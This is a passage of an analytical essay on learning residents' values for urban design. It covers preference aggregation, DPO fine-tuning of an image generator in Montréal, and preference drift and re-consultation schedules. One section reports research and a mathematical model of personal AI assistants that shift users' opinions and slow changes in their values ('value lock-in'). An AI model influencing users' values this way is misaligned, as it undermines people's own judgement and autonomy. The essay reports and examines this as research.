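The three weights add up to 1, and a journey scores higher on the relevant value if it is faster, cheaper or more comfortable. The program starts with random weights. It puts each person in the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members, and repeats these two steps. Occasionally it also adds or removes a group, in case the current grouping is poor.

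Two measures show how good a division is. Representativeness is the average share of people's choices that their own group's weights predict. Conciseness is how often the two most similar groups would choose differently. The method looks for a division with a high value of:

conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

An extra group therefore has to fit people better without nearly duplicating a group that already exists.

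The data came from 388 people in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. A single set of weights for everyone matched 80.7% of their choices, and separate weights for three groups matched 84.5%. In the three-group version, about 262 people cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 mainly about time and 38 mainly about money.

That is a modest improvement. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also trained an ordinary preference model with no groups and no named values, and it matched 96.4% of the choices. Some of that accuracy may come from memorisation, but the result suggests that most of the errors made with a single set of weights had little to do with differences between groups.

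The groups may also reflect why people were travelling more than what they value. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared about time, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers were twice as common as average in the group that cared about money. The same person may want the fastest train to a meeting and the cheapest one to the shops. A developer who used this method for a square would need to ask the same people on several occasions before concluding that the results reflected their values.

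If the method did work for squares, it could show that parents, traders and older residents weigh play, trade and quiet differently, which is much more informative than an average. But the city would still have the three rankings that go in a circle. The method doesn't determine whether the largest group should win, the groups should take turns, or the city should protect whichever group would do worst. MaxMin-RLHF, the technique it adapts, uses the last rule and trains a model to serve the worst-served group as well as possible, but that rule is a moral choice that the clustering doesn't justify.

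Choosing the number of groups also takes judgement. The ratio was highest with two groups, but two groups matched only 81.5% of choices, barely more than a single group did, so the researchers preferred three. In a city, the number of groups could determine whether a small group, such as blind residents, appears separately or is merged into a larger one.

It is also risky to assume that everyone agrees on what each value means, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that this assumption may fail in multicultural societies. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) gives an example from Montréal. When a prompt mentions safety, an image generator may add police to the scene, which changes what safety means for groups that the police treat differently. So two groups could give safety the same weight but want opposite things from a public square.

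### From 634 ideas to one label

The Montréal project LIVS (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces) shows how much aggregation can happen before training begins. Mushkani and colleagues contacted 100 community organisations and worked with 30 of them over two years, including disability groups, immigrant centres and LGBTQ organisations. In six workshops, 28 participants described their reactions to pairs of photographs of public spaces, which produced 634 concepts. Researchers and participants merged these into 35 criteria and then into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. They chose the six by importance and local relevance as well as by how often people had mentioned them.

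Participants also wrote 440 descriptions of public spaces, and a language model wrote about 2,900 more. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL made up to 20 pictures for each description. Early testers had found the pictures hard to tell apart, so a program kept the four that differed most.

Eighteen annotators then compared the pictures in pairs. Judging all six criteria at once had tired people in the pilot, so each comparison covered only three, chosen at random. For each criterion, the annotator moved a slider towards the better picture or left it in the middle. This gave 37,710 usable comparisons, of which the researchers used 35,510 to fine-tune the generator with DPO.

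DPO required a majority vote, so the researchers chose the picture in each pair that won on more of the pair's three criteria. Suppose an annotator slightly prefers the left picture for safety and comfort, at 0.1 each on a slider that runs to 1, and strongly prefers the right one for accessibility, at the full 1. The average favors the right picture by about 0.27, but the majority vote selects the left one. The generator then learns to make more pictures like the one this person found much less accessible.

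The random draw of criteria adds another problem. Suppose the left picture is better for safety, comfort and invitingness, and the right one for accessibility, inclusivity and diversity. There are 20 ways to draw three criteria out of six, and the left picture wins in ten of them. Chance therefore decides which picture counts as better, and the label doesn't show that the criteria conflicted.

The majority vote hides conflicts between criteria within each person's answers. Fine-tuning then pools the labels of all 18 annotators into one generator, which also loses the disagreements between people. Mushkani and colleagues recognise the first problem and suggest methods that handle several goals at once. It would be simpler to keep the original slider positions and check how many labels change under a rule other than the majority vote. If very few do, the majority vote did little harm.

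### What the tuned generator learned

The researchers then tested the tuned generator against the original. In 2,100 comparisons by 25 participants, the tuned version won 700 and the original won 300. The other 1,100 were neutral judgements, meaning that the participant preferred neither picture. (The original paper gives the total as 2,200, but its counts add up to 2,100, the figure in Mushkani's later work.)

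Among the 1,000 decisive answers, 70% favoured the tuned version. Mushkani gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, but calculates it as if every answer were independent. Each participant gave 84 answers on average, and one person's answers tend to be similar, so the real margin is wider. Even so, a lead this large is probably not due to chance.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond the people involved. Most participants leaned towards the tuned version, but two who had joined after the workshops that set the criteria showed no clear preference. Two people are too few to prove much, though their responses raise the possibility that the generator learned the taste of a group that had spent two years talking together. A test with Montréal residents who had never heard of the project would help to settle this.

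The improvement was also uneven. The tuned version was strongest on comfort and invitingness, and often drew clearer paths and better seating, but it didn't reliably draw ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. In one published example, when the researchers asked for a shopping mall with ramps, a version tuned only on accessibility added more stairs.

Inclusivity and diversity received the most neutral judgements, likely for several reasons. Annotators said inclusivity was hard to judge from a picture because it depends on things like whether a place respects people's religious needs. The generator seldom drew features that would have helped them, such as multilingual signs. The instructions also told annotators to judge only the space and ignore any people in it, so they could not consider whether a square was shown with different kinds of people, which is some of the best evidence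 about diversity.

These reasons may reinforce each other. If annotators can't see a difference on a criterion, they give fewer decisive answers about it, so the generator learns less about it and its new pictures also differ little on it. Mushkani and colleagues found that criteria with more training answers improved more, and suggest that further data could help. But annotators may have given more answers about comfort because benches are easy to see, and a generator that can't draw a usable ramp won't necessarily improve with another 10,000 comparisons.

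### Whether neutral judgements call for discussion

Mushkani argues that developers should treat neutral judgements as evidence, not noise. If people won't rank two images on inclusivity, the city should review the system, narrow its use or consult residents another way, such as through a discussion about what the criterion means. It shouldn't keep tuning the generator until people rank the images.

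A simpler explanation is that many of the pictures looked alike. The test compared two versions of the same generator, and the tuning may have changed many pictures only slightly. The training pairs, by contrast, came from sets that a program had selected for their differences. Mushkani and colleagues also allow that some changes were too subtle to notice. On this reading, a neutral judgement would mean that the person couldn't tell the two pictures apart, and there would be no need to discuss it.

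Mushkani checked this in his thesis by measuring how similar the two pictures in each pair were, using a model that compares the content of images. Neutral judgements were more common when the pictures were similar or of poor quality, which supports the simpler explanation. But they remained common for inclusivity and diversity even when the pictures were clear and different. He concludes that these two criteria are genuinely contested.

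The check is sensible, but he reports it without figures, so we can't tell how many of the 1,100 neutral judgements each explanation covers. The check also doesn't separate a conflict of values from a lack of evidence. Two squares can look very different, one with a fountain and one with trees, and neither may show who feels welcome there. An honest judge would leave the slider in the middle for both, and everyone else might do the same without disagreeing at all.

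In a real conflict between residents, some would consistently prefer the fountain and others the trees, so their answers would be decisive and opposed. To find such conflicts, researchers need to show the same pair to many people. Counting neutral answers is a poor substitute.

The cheapest improvement would be to ask people why they chose neither. They could pick from four reasons, each of which calls for a different response:

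| Reason for choosing neither | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The pictures look the same | Show pictures that differ more |
| The picture doesn't show what I need to know | Provide a description, a model or a site visit |
| Each is better in some ways | Discuss which of these matter most here |
| Both are fine | Build the cheaper one |

In his thesis, Mushkani similarly matches patterns of neutral judgements with possible causes and recommends a response to each. For instance, if neutral answers cluster around certain prompts, he would rewrite those prompts. This is a better guide than the general claim that neutral judgements call for discussion, but he infers participants' reasons from patterns when they could state them.

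People gave fewer neutral judgements of pictures made from residents' descriptions than of pictures made from the language model's, perhaps because the residents were more specific. So at least some of the indecision came from the pictures rather than the people judging them.

Whatever the reasons for the neutral judgements, participants preferred the tuned generator's picture in only a third of all comparisons. A planner who presented its images as what Montréal residents want would be going well beyond the evidence.

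### Discussion before a vote

Aggregation rules combine people's judgements without changing them, but people can change their judgements during a discussion. In Street Review, Mushkani found that some participants reinterpreted a criterion or noticed different features after talking.

Discussion can help even if nobody changes their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting can't go in a circle if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when all the options lie along one line, such as from quiet to busy, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The middle voter's favourite then wins.

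Suppose the garden is the quietest use of the square, the market is the busiest and the lawn is in between. The parents' and older residents' rankings fit this scale from quiet to busy, but the traders' ranking doesn't, because they like the market best and put the lawn, the middle option, last. If a discussion persuaded the traders that liveliness is what matters, they would rank the lawn second and the garden third. The lawn would then beat the market with the votes of parents and older residents, and beat the garden with the votes of parents and traders. Every group would keep its favourite, but the majority preferences would no longer form a circle.

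The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues (2013) that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to fitting along a single line, but it won't always. If residents care about both noise and cost, there may be no single line that fits their preferences, and a chairperson who insists on one would be deciding what the argument is about.

The main advantage of discussion is that people can invent new options. Residents might propose a lawn with a market on Saturdays and a garden along the quiet side. An aggregation rule could not have chosen this plan because it was not among the original three. Discussion is therefore most useful early, while the plan is still easy to change.

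Homayounirad (2023), in *Designing the Built Environment Through Hybrid Intelligence*, proposes an online platform for this stage that would combine discussion with design patterns, Christopher Alexander's term for reusable solutions to common design problems. Participants would comment on a pattern and explain what they want from it. AI agents would identify the values behind the comments, link them to suitable patterns, and connect people who share a concern or disagree about one. Participants would then argue for the solutions they prefer and vote on the results.

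This could let far more people take part than fit in a community hall. But it is an untested research plan. Homayounirad acknowledges that agreeing on a common set of values can be slow and difficult, and that the approach may not suit every project.

The plan also still aggregates judgements in two places. First, the agents would analyse which values people discuss most, which could favour people with the most time to comment. The Montréal project avoided relying on frequency alone when it chose its six criteria, and a platform like this should do the same. It could also show participants which values the software found in their comments and let them correct any mistakes. Second, the final vote needs a rule, so the circle could come back if residents still disagree.

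Mushkani would allow cities to combine judgements where people largely agree and have negotiated a standard. On contested matters, he would report each group's results separately and keep a public record of which values are agreed and which are contested. This shows disagreements that a single average would hide, but the city still has to choose one design for a square. Residents should agree on a fallback rule before the discussion starts, such as a vote in which no plan can win if any group scores it below 4. Without such a rule, the square stays as it is until everyone agrees, so anyone who prefers it that way can block change by refusing every compromise.

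## When a changed answer is a changed value

Suppose a city builds a square that its residents chose from pictures. Ten years later, the city shows residents the same pictures and gets different answers. A design system trained on the first answers will now predict residents' judgements less accurately. This gradual divergence between what a model learned and what people now judge is called drift.

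A value change is a lasting change in what people hold to be good. People also change their answers for other reasons, so drift in their answers doesn't by itself show that their values have changed.

### Five reasons for a different answer

Some changes in residents' answers are noise. A resident who finds two courtyards about equally attractive may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday, perhaps because she was tired or the other picture loaded first.

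Other residents will have reconsidered what they value. A man who voted against benches to keep rough sleepers away may decide that a public square should have room for them too. This is a value change because his idea of a good square has changed. If he had only learned that benches don't attract rough sleepers, he would have changed his answer without changing his values.

People's answers can also change because their circumstances have changed. A couple who start working from home may want a door on their living room. They valued quiet before, but they used to get it at the office.

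The population may also have changed. If young families replace retired couples around the square, the average answer can shift without anybody changing their mind.

Finally, the design system or its buildings may have influenced people. If every new block in a district comes without balconies, children who grow up there may never think to ask for one. The system would then learn that people don't want balconies, partly because its own buildings lacked them.

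People's choices can also change their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research which found that choosing something changes a preference mostly when that preference was initially weak or uncertain. So a buyer with no firm view on open kitchens may come to like the one she bought, but a family that needs to keep guests away from the cooking probably won't.

### The same kidney patients, ten times

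Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, carefully measured how often people change their answers, though in medicine rather than architecture. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The study followed *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which had fewer than 50 participants at a time.

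Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, so someone who completed all five sessions judged each pair ten times. The software shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' left and right positions, which made the repeats harder to recognise. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

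When these participants answered the same case repeatedly, an average of 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the case, differed from the one they usually gave. The 20% figure is more than half the rate expected from guessing. Someone who flipped a coin for each of ten answers would average about 38%, not 50%, because whichever side came up more often would count as the usual answer.

People were steadiest on the easiest cases, where seven facts favoured one patient and only one the other. They were less steady if they took more facts into account. Keswani and colleagues argue from these patterns that the changes aren't just random. But the link with difficulty doesn't prove much, because noise would produce it too. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same choice about 95% of the time when two options' scores differ by 3, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2, even though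 the person's values stay the same.

The researchers also trained a simple model on each person's answers from each session, then checked how far the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (the correlation was −0.12). They divided the participants at the midpoint on both measures:

| | Steadier models | Less steady models |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
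| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

Both groups in the top row came to rely more on the few facts that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, which would be a reason to trust their later answers, or they may have got tired and taken a short cut, which would be a reason to trust their earlier ones. Their choices look the same either way. The 55 people kept weighing many facts in much the same way, and the 153 kept changing how much weight they gave each fact.

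AI models were worst at predicting the answers of the 153 people. Separate preference models for each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest 147. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model made more errors in all four groups than the individual models did. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because a model that always gives the same answer to a question can't match both answers from someone who changes theirs.

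The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In three of four tests for the 153 people, the models' errors increased significantly with the number of questions since training. This increase is harder to explain as steady noise. Something about these people was changing over the sessions, though it may only have been their attention.

The study allowed up to two weeks, and those who finished all five sessions took just over eight days on average. That is long enough to show how much answers vary when hardly anything in people's lives has changed, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how values change over decades. Day-to-day variation may cancel out over the years, and the study was too short for parenthood, old age or the arrival of a new generation to affect the results. Scaling eight days of change up to thirty years would therefore be meaningless.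 Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods.

A short study can still make a long one much more useful, because it measures the noise that researchers need to subtract. Suppose a city shows residents some pairs of pictures twice on the same day, and 18% of the second answers differ from the first. Ten years later it asks the same people again, and 30% of answers differ from those a decade earlier. If answers are equally noisy in both years, and c is the share of preferences that really changed, then:

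0.30 = 0.18 × (1 − c) + 0.82 × c

This gives c of about 0.19, so roughly a fifth of the preferences changed, not 30%. The city would still have to find out why they changed. Keswani and colleagues had same-day repeats, but their main measure pools them with repeats from different days. Reporting the two separately would have shown how much of the 6% to 20% occurred within a single sitting of about 22 minutes.

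### Bigger houses and an ugly city hall

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked Americans the same question about neighbourhoods since 2019. People choose between larger houses that are farther apart, with schools, shops and restaurants several miles away, and smaller houses close together with those places within walking distance. Van Green (2026), in *Majority of Americans prefer spread-out communities with big houses*, reports the share who chose the larger houses:

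| 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 60% | 57% | 55% |

Changed circumstances explain the seven-point rise between 2019 and 2021, and the later fall, better than a change in values does, although the survey didn't ask people for their reasons. Pro Builder's *Larger and Farther Apart Gaining Popularity* (2021) pointed out at the time that the rise came during the pandemic, a period of remote work, remote schooling and restrictions on indoor dining. A spare room is worth more to someone who has to work in it, and living near a restaurant is worth less when nobody can eat there. By January 2026, five of the seven points had been lost. A developer who looked only at the 2019 and 2021 answers might have concluded that Americans were coming to value space over company.

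The remaining two-point difference is too small to support a theory. Because the published figures are totals, it could also hide many individual changes. If a tenth of Americans had switched to preferring larger houses and about as many had switched away, the totals would hardly have changed.

The 2026 survey also shows how easily a change in who lives somewhere can look like a change in what people think. In the survey, 62% of people aged 50 to 64 preferred larger houses, compared with 46% of those under 30. Suppose a neighbourhood had only these two age groups, and each answered as it did nationally. If 70% of residents were in the older group, 57% of the neighbourhood would prefer larger houses. If 70% were in the younger group, 51% would. That six-point difference is nearly as large as the pandemic swing, and it could arise without anyone changing their opinion.

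A building can also gain official protection while people still dislike it. Boston City Hall, a Brutalist concrete building, dates from 1968. The Boston Landmarks Commission voted nine to none on 10 December 2024 to make it a landmark, according to the commission's minutes (Boston Landmarks Commission, 2025). The mayor signed the decision two days later, and a 31-day waiting period ended on 12 January 2025 without the city council having to approve it, according to *Boston Landmarks Commission votes to landmark City Hall* (Racioppi, 2024). The City of Boston now describes the building as one of its most iconic public places.

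A 2023 poll by the news site Boston.com gives no sign that public taste had caught up with the architects' by the time the commission voted to make Boston City Hall a landmark. More than 60% of respondents called it the ugliest building in the city, as WBZ NewsRadio's *Officials Voted To Name Boston City Hall A Historic Landmark* reports. The true share may be lower, since a poll like this probably attracts people with strong feelings.

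The commission and the poll respondents were also judging different things. Someone can find a building hideous and still want the city to keep it as a record of its time. A design system that learned only from votes on beauty would have ranked City Hall among the first buildings to demolish, while one that learned only from landmark decisions might infer that Bostonians love concrete buildings.

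### Which moment's judgement to follow

When a changed answer is only noise, pooling the answers from both dates gives a better estimate than using either alone. In other cases, one of the two judgements is often the better one to use. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper about how people decide what to find out before a choice, suggests that which one to use depends on why the preference changed. The earlier preference seems right if the person gave in to temptation, and the later one if the change came from illness or parenthood.

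Impatience can change a home buyer's answer even when their values stay the same. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a common economic model of impatience, people count today's costs and benefits in full and multiply all later ones by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 0.7, and insulation costs a buyer 80 and will save 100. A year before the purchase, both amounts lie in the future, so they count as 56 and 70, and the buyer wants the insulation. On the day of signing, the cost counts as 80 and the saving still counts as 70, so the buyer drops the insulation. A design system that always trusted the latest answer would wrongly learn that people don't care about warm homes.

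When people's answers change because their circumstances have changed, the weight to give the new answers depends largely on how long those circumstances will last compared with the building. Someone who has started to use a wheelchair permanently needs a step-free entrance, and her earlier indifference to steps is no longer relevant. People's preferences during the pandemic in 2021 were sincere too, but a suburb laid out around them will long outlast the restaurant closures. A sliding partition for a home office would have met the same need and been easy to remove.

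A later judgement is usually better informed than an earlier one. People who have lived with an open kitchen, for example, know things about it that they couldn't learn from a picture. But living with it may also have changed what they like, so the better-informed judgement shouldn't always take precedence.

The philosopher Pettigrew discusses this problem in a paper on nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without forcing them. One test of whether a nudge was legitimate is whether people approve of it afterwards, but L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein object that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Likewise, a developer can't justify windowless corridors just by showing that the residents have stopped minding them.

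Asking people what they have learned helps in judging a changed answer. If residents now prefer a closed kitchen because cooking smells reached the bedrooms, they have a reason they could have given their earlier selves. If they can only say they've got used to something, their later answer deserves less weight.

The five reasons therefore call for different responses from whoever maintains a design system:

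| Why the answers changed | Which judgement to use |
|---|---|
| Noise | Both, pooled |
| Considered change of mind | The later one |
| Changed circumstances | The later one, for features that last no longer than the circumstances |
| Changed population | The current residents', at least for whatever the next ones can alter |
| Influence of the system or its buildings | Neither, until people have seen real alternatives |

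Noise and a considered change of mind call for conflicting responses. If a developer treats every changed answer as noise and averages it with earlier ones, the model will keep reflecting opinions that people have given up. Treating every change as a new value avoids this, but it means rebuilding the model around answers someone gave on a bad day.

Mistakes also matter more when nobody can undo them. New York let a railway company demolish the old Pennsylvania Station in the 1960s, and the outcry helped bring about the city's landmarks law. A city that keeps a building it dislikes can change its mind later, which is a reason to want stronger evidence of a lasting change in values before demolishing a building than before repainting it.

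### A weighted average of past, present and future

Sometimes a person can see the change coming, and the judgements before and after it are both sincere and well informed. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives the example of Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. She values making her own decisions a little less than conformity, but still enough that police work would frustrate her. She also knows that police training would probably make her value conformity more, and then the job would suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Under standard decision theory, she should choose by her values, but the theory doesn't specify whether to use her present values or her future ones.

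Pettigrew proposes that she treat her past, present and future selves as members of a group and take a weighted average of how good each of them considers an outcome:

group value = a × past + b × present + c × future

The weights a, b and c lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For factual questions, such as how likely a promotion is, Aneri should use her current beliefs. All her selves want to get the facts right, so none can complain if she relies on her best current estimate, but they could complain if she used only her current values.

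Suppose a woman is commissioning a house. She has always wanted an open plan, but expects to want rooms with doors once her children are teenagers. She scores the two designs from 0 to 10 on behalf of each self:

| | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open plan | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Rooms with doors | 4 | 5 | 8 |

With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the open plan scores 6.6 and the rooms with doors score 5.8. If she moves 0.2 of the weight from her present self to her future self, the rooms with doors score 6.4 and the open plan scores 5.6.

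So the choice depends on how much weight each self gets. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew argues that future selves deserve some weight because they live with the results, and that past selves deserve some if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. But he says this leaves "a lot of wiggle room".

Susanne Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) objects that the theory is therefore of limited practical use. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can irrevocably promise a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he'll want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves who resemble the current one, which favours the charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity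 later. By the same reasoning, she should buy the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give the charitable self more weight because its values are morally better, but the weighted average provides no way to tell whether that is right.

This objection seems correct, but it doesn't make the proposal useless. If the woman writes down the weights, she has to admit how much she is discounting her own future, and an architect could show her which weights would change the decision. She still has to choose the weights for reasons outside the formula.

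It's also doubtful whether she can separate her present values from the weights. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that someone's current values may already include how much they care about their future selves. If the woman gave the open plan an 8 after thinking about her teenagers, averaging in her future score counts the teenagers twice.

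Pettigrew also concedes that his rule can give different advice depending on how finely someone describes the options. He proposes describing them in terms of everything that any of the selves will ever care about. That may be possible for one person deciding about a career. It is much harder for a building, since few architects in 1968 would have described a house by whether its roof suited solar panels.

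The people in a building also change. The woman's future self will remember her and has some reason to forgive her, but the next owner is a stranger. Whether to give that stranger's wishes some weight is a question of fairness between people, which we can't settle with a theory about a single life.

### An assistant that holds its user back

Pettigrew's selves change whether or not anyone is studying them, but a system that learns people's values may also change those values. There is already evidence of this in chatbots. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views towards the model's. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

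The three Google DeepMind researchers built a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns from its user and influences them. Each person's values are a point, V, in a space. The assistant's estimate of those values is another point, M. A third point, E, is the set of values that would serve the person best under current social conditions, and it moves as those conditions change.

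At each step, the assistant moves part of the way towards the user:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t)

The learning rate λ sets how far. If λ is 0.1, the assistant closes a tenth of the gap each time. The user's values change for four reasons:

V(t+1) = V(t) + random change + s × (N(t) − V(t)) + α × (M(t) − V(t)) + w × (E(t) − V(t))

N is the average of the user's neighbours, so s is the strength of social influence. The assistant pulls users towards its picture of them with strength α, and learning from experience pulls them towards E with strength w.

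If we ignore the neighbours and the random changes, and E moves at a constant speed v, then in the long run all three points move at that speed, one behind another. The assistant moves by λ times its distance from the user, so λ × (V − M) = v, and the steady gap between them is v/λ. With v = 0.002 and λ = 0.1, the gap is 0.02.

The assistant ends up exactly 0.02 behind its user, however strongly it influences them (α). But α does affect how far the user falls behind E. The user has to move 0.002 per step to keep up. If α is 0.1, the assistant pulls them back by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per step, so experience has to move them forward by 0.004. With w = 0.05, that happens only when the user is 0.08 behind E, because 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004. Without the assistant's influence, the user would be 0.04 behind.

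The table shows the equations' results for three strengths of influence. The last column is the time a user eventually takes to halve the remaining distance to E after a single sudden change in conditions.

| Influence α | Gap between user and assistant | User's distance from E | Steps to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 89 |

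The assistant slows changes in the user's values because its picture of the user is always slightly out of date. When those values change, it draws the user back towards the old ones, and the stronger its influence, the more it cancels what they learn from experience.

This is hard to notice because the assistant's predictions stay just as accurate. In the researchers' model, people stop using an assistant when it no longer fits them, but a gap of 0.02 would still leave the probability of use at 99.8%. A developer who only checked the system against its users' current answers would find nothing wrong, even if those users were six times as far behind as they would have been on their own.

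Tomašev and colleagues call the result value lock-in. In one simulation, a strongly influenced population stayed far from E throughout the 120 steps after a large shock. "Lock-in" may be an exaggeration, at least in the simplified equations, where users eventually catch up once E stops moving, though they take several times as long.

Updating the assistant faster removes most of the problem. If λ were 1, so that the assistant fully caught up at every step, a user with α = 0.1 would be 0.044 behind E, almost as close as without any influence. The researchers also suggest weakening the assistant's influence while its user is adapting, but warn that this isn't enough by itself, because an assistant whose picture is still out of date pulls the user back once its influence recovers. They acknowledge that rapid updates could make a real system swing back and forth, which seems likely if it treats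 noise as real change.

### Should values follow conditions?

The researchers measure how well people do by how close their values are to E, so falling behind E is bad by definition in this model. Their proof that stronger influence always increases the long-run error relies on that definition. People who keep up with E get a high score even if it moves somewhere terrible.

The history of cities gives good reason to doubt that values should follow conditions. In the 1950s, Boston drove an elevated motorway through its centre to adapt to the car. A resident who still valued quiet streets would have counted as poorly adapted, and an assistant that reminded her of her old values as a burden. Decades later the city put the road underground. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that their model can't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, and that attachment to older values sometimes protects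 people.

E also depends on an unstated choice of what counts as doing well. The values that help a tenant get on with her landlord may not help her get the damp fixed. So the result is most useful as a conditional claim that if people have good reason to change, an influential system with an outdated picture of them will slow them down.

### From assistants to buildings

A personal assistant can update its picture of its user every day, but a finished building stays as it was built. In the equations, the building is like an assistant with λ = 0, which never learns. With α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, people's values would then move at only a third of the speed of E and fall further behind it for as long as the building stood.

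That calculation assumes that buildings pull people's values towards the ones used to design them, which is far from certain. Boston City Hall had stood for 55 years when most respondents to the poll called it the city's ugliest building. Buildings can also push people's values the other way, so α might be zero or even negative. They probably influence what people expect more than what they value, as when residents judge a street's greenery against the streets they know.

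The model's numbers don't apply directly to real cities either, because a step has no fixed length in years and the researchers assumed the values of v, λ, α and w rather than measuring them. A city therefore can't use a gap of 0.02 to judge how wrong its design system is. The simulations also keep the same people throughout, which Tomašev and colleagues accept makes sense only within a generation, and most buildings last longer than that.

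One extension fits buildings better than the basic model because it lets E respond to what people value, as laws and institutions do. People who are slow to change then also slow down their surroundings, which the researchers call double stagnation. If E responds to people as strongly as people learn from E, it moves at half the speed outside forces alone would give it when the assistants have no influence, and at a seventh when α is 0.5 and λ is 0.1. Streets and homes respond to people's values in a similar way. If residents ask for what they know and a design system draws it, the next generation will know much the same things.

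Unlike a personal assistant, a design system used in many countries may also apply one developer's idea of a good home to everybody. In another version of the model, assistants pull all their users towards values that the developer has set, and differences between communities shrink even if the communities hardly influence one another. For a city that wants to keep its own way of building, this is probably a bigger worry than a personal assistant that is slightly out of date.

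Researchers could test for such influence, without assuming anything about E, by comparing similar districts, some with many buildings by the same design system and some with few. Residents of both should judge the same pictures, including designs the system would never draw, such as the balconies it stopped building. If people in the first group want balconies less than people in the second, and didn't before the system arrived, their new answers are weak evidence that leaving balconies out was right.

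## How often people must be consulted again

Once a developer has separated real change from noise, they must decide when to re-ground the model, which means consulting people again and correcting the model based on what they say. Re-grounding costs money and uses up residents' patience, but until it happens, the design system keeps drawing homes to suit values that people no longer hold.

### An interval from three assumptions

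The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose a city uses a design system for all its new housing, and the system is right about residents' values on the day of a consultation. Those values then move away from what the system learned at a constant rate, v. The distance between them is the share of comparisons between two designs in which residents' real preference has changed since the consultation. If v is 0.02 a year, the distance is 2% after one year and 10% after five.

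Suppose also that a distance of x costs the city k × x² a year, because new homes suit people less well than they could. Squaring the distance makes small mistakes cost little, which is usually realistic, since a system that slightly misjudges how much people like balconies will draw nearly the same building. If k is 10 million euros, a distance of 0.02 costs 4,000 euros a year and a distance of 0.1 costs 100,000. Each consultation costs c, which is 60,000 euros.

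If the city consults people every T years, the distance t years after a consultation is vt, and the error then costs k v² t² a year. Adding this up from 0 to T gives k v² T³/3, and dividing by T gives the average per year. The consultations themselves cost c/T a year, so:

average yearly cost = c/T + k v² T²/3

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + 2k v² T/3, equals zero, which gives:

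T³ = 3c/(2 k v²)

| Speed of change, v | Best interval | Distance just before the next consultation | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.8 years | 5.6% | 31,900 euros |
| 0.002 | 13.1 years | 2.6% | 6,900 euros |

Because the interval is cubed in the formula, it is fairly insensitive to the figures. If a consultation costs eight times as much, the interval only doubles. A personal assistant that updates constantly stays a fixed distance v/λ behind its user's values, while the city's system falls steadily further behind between consultations and catches up all at once at each one.

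The cost of error, k, depends on how much the city is building. A town that builds nothing for ten years can safely let its system go out of date, as long as it consults people before building again. A city planning a large project should probably consult people first, even if its next scheduled consultation is not yet due.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that values change steadily, but preferences can jump, as Americans' preference for larger houses did during the pandemic. If a jump of that size, 0.07, happened in the city just after a consultation, the error would cost 49,000 euros a year. By the next consultation 13 years later, that would add up to about 640,000 euros, more than ten times the price of an extra consultation, which would pay for itself in about 15 months.

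But a jump like that can fade, so it makes sense to ask people soon after a shock and again a year or two later, before building anything permanent based on the new answers.

Values may also wander, so that one year's change partly undoes the last. The expected squared distance then grows in proportion to time instead of time squared. If s is the typical change in one year, the best interval becomes:

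T² = 2c/(k s²)

With s = 0.02 this gives 5.5 years, about twice the interval for steady change at the same yearly rate. So a city needs to know both how much values change in a typical year and whether those changes accumulate in one direction.

A city doesn't know v, and I can find good measurements of changing tastes only in other fields. *SIFT* (2026), a study of Airbnb's search logs, compared each guest's use of search filters in two separate twelve-month periods, matched by season. Filter use changed much faster than the share of filtered searches that ended in a booking. That share still changed by 24.2% on average, with more weight given to heavily used filters, and by 88.3% for one filter. These numbers don't give a usable estimate of v for homes, because the same person may want a beach villa one year and a mountain cabin the next. Matching by season is still worth copying, because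 a city that asks about squares in July and again in January may mistake the effect of the weather for a change in values.

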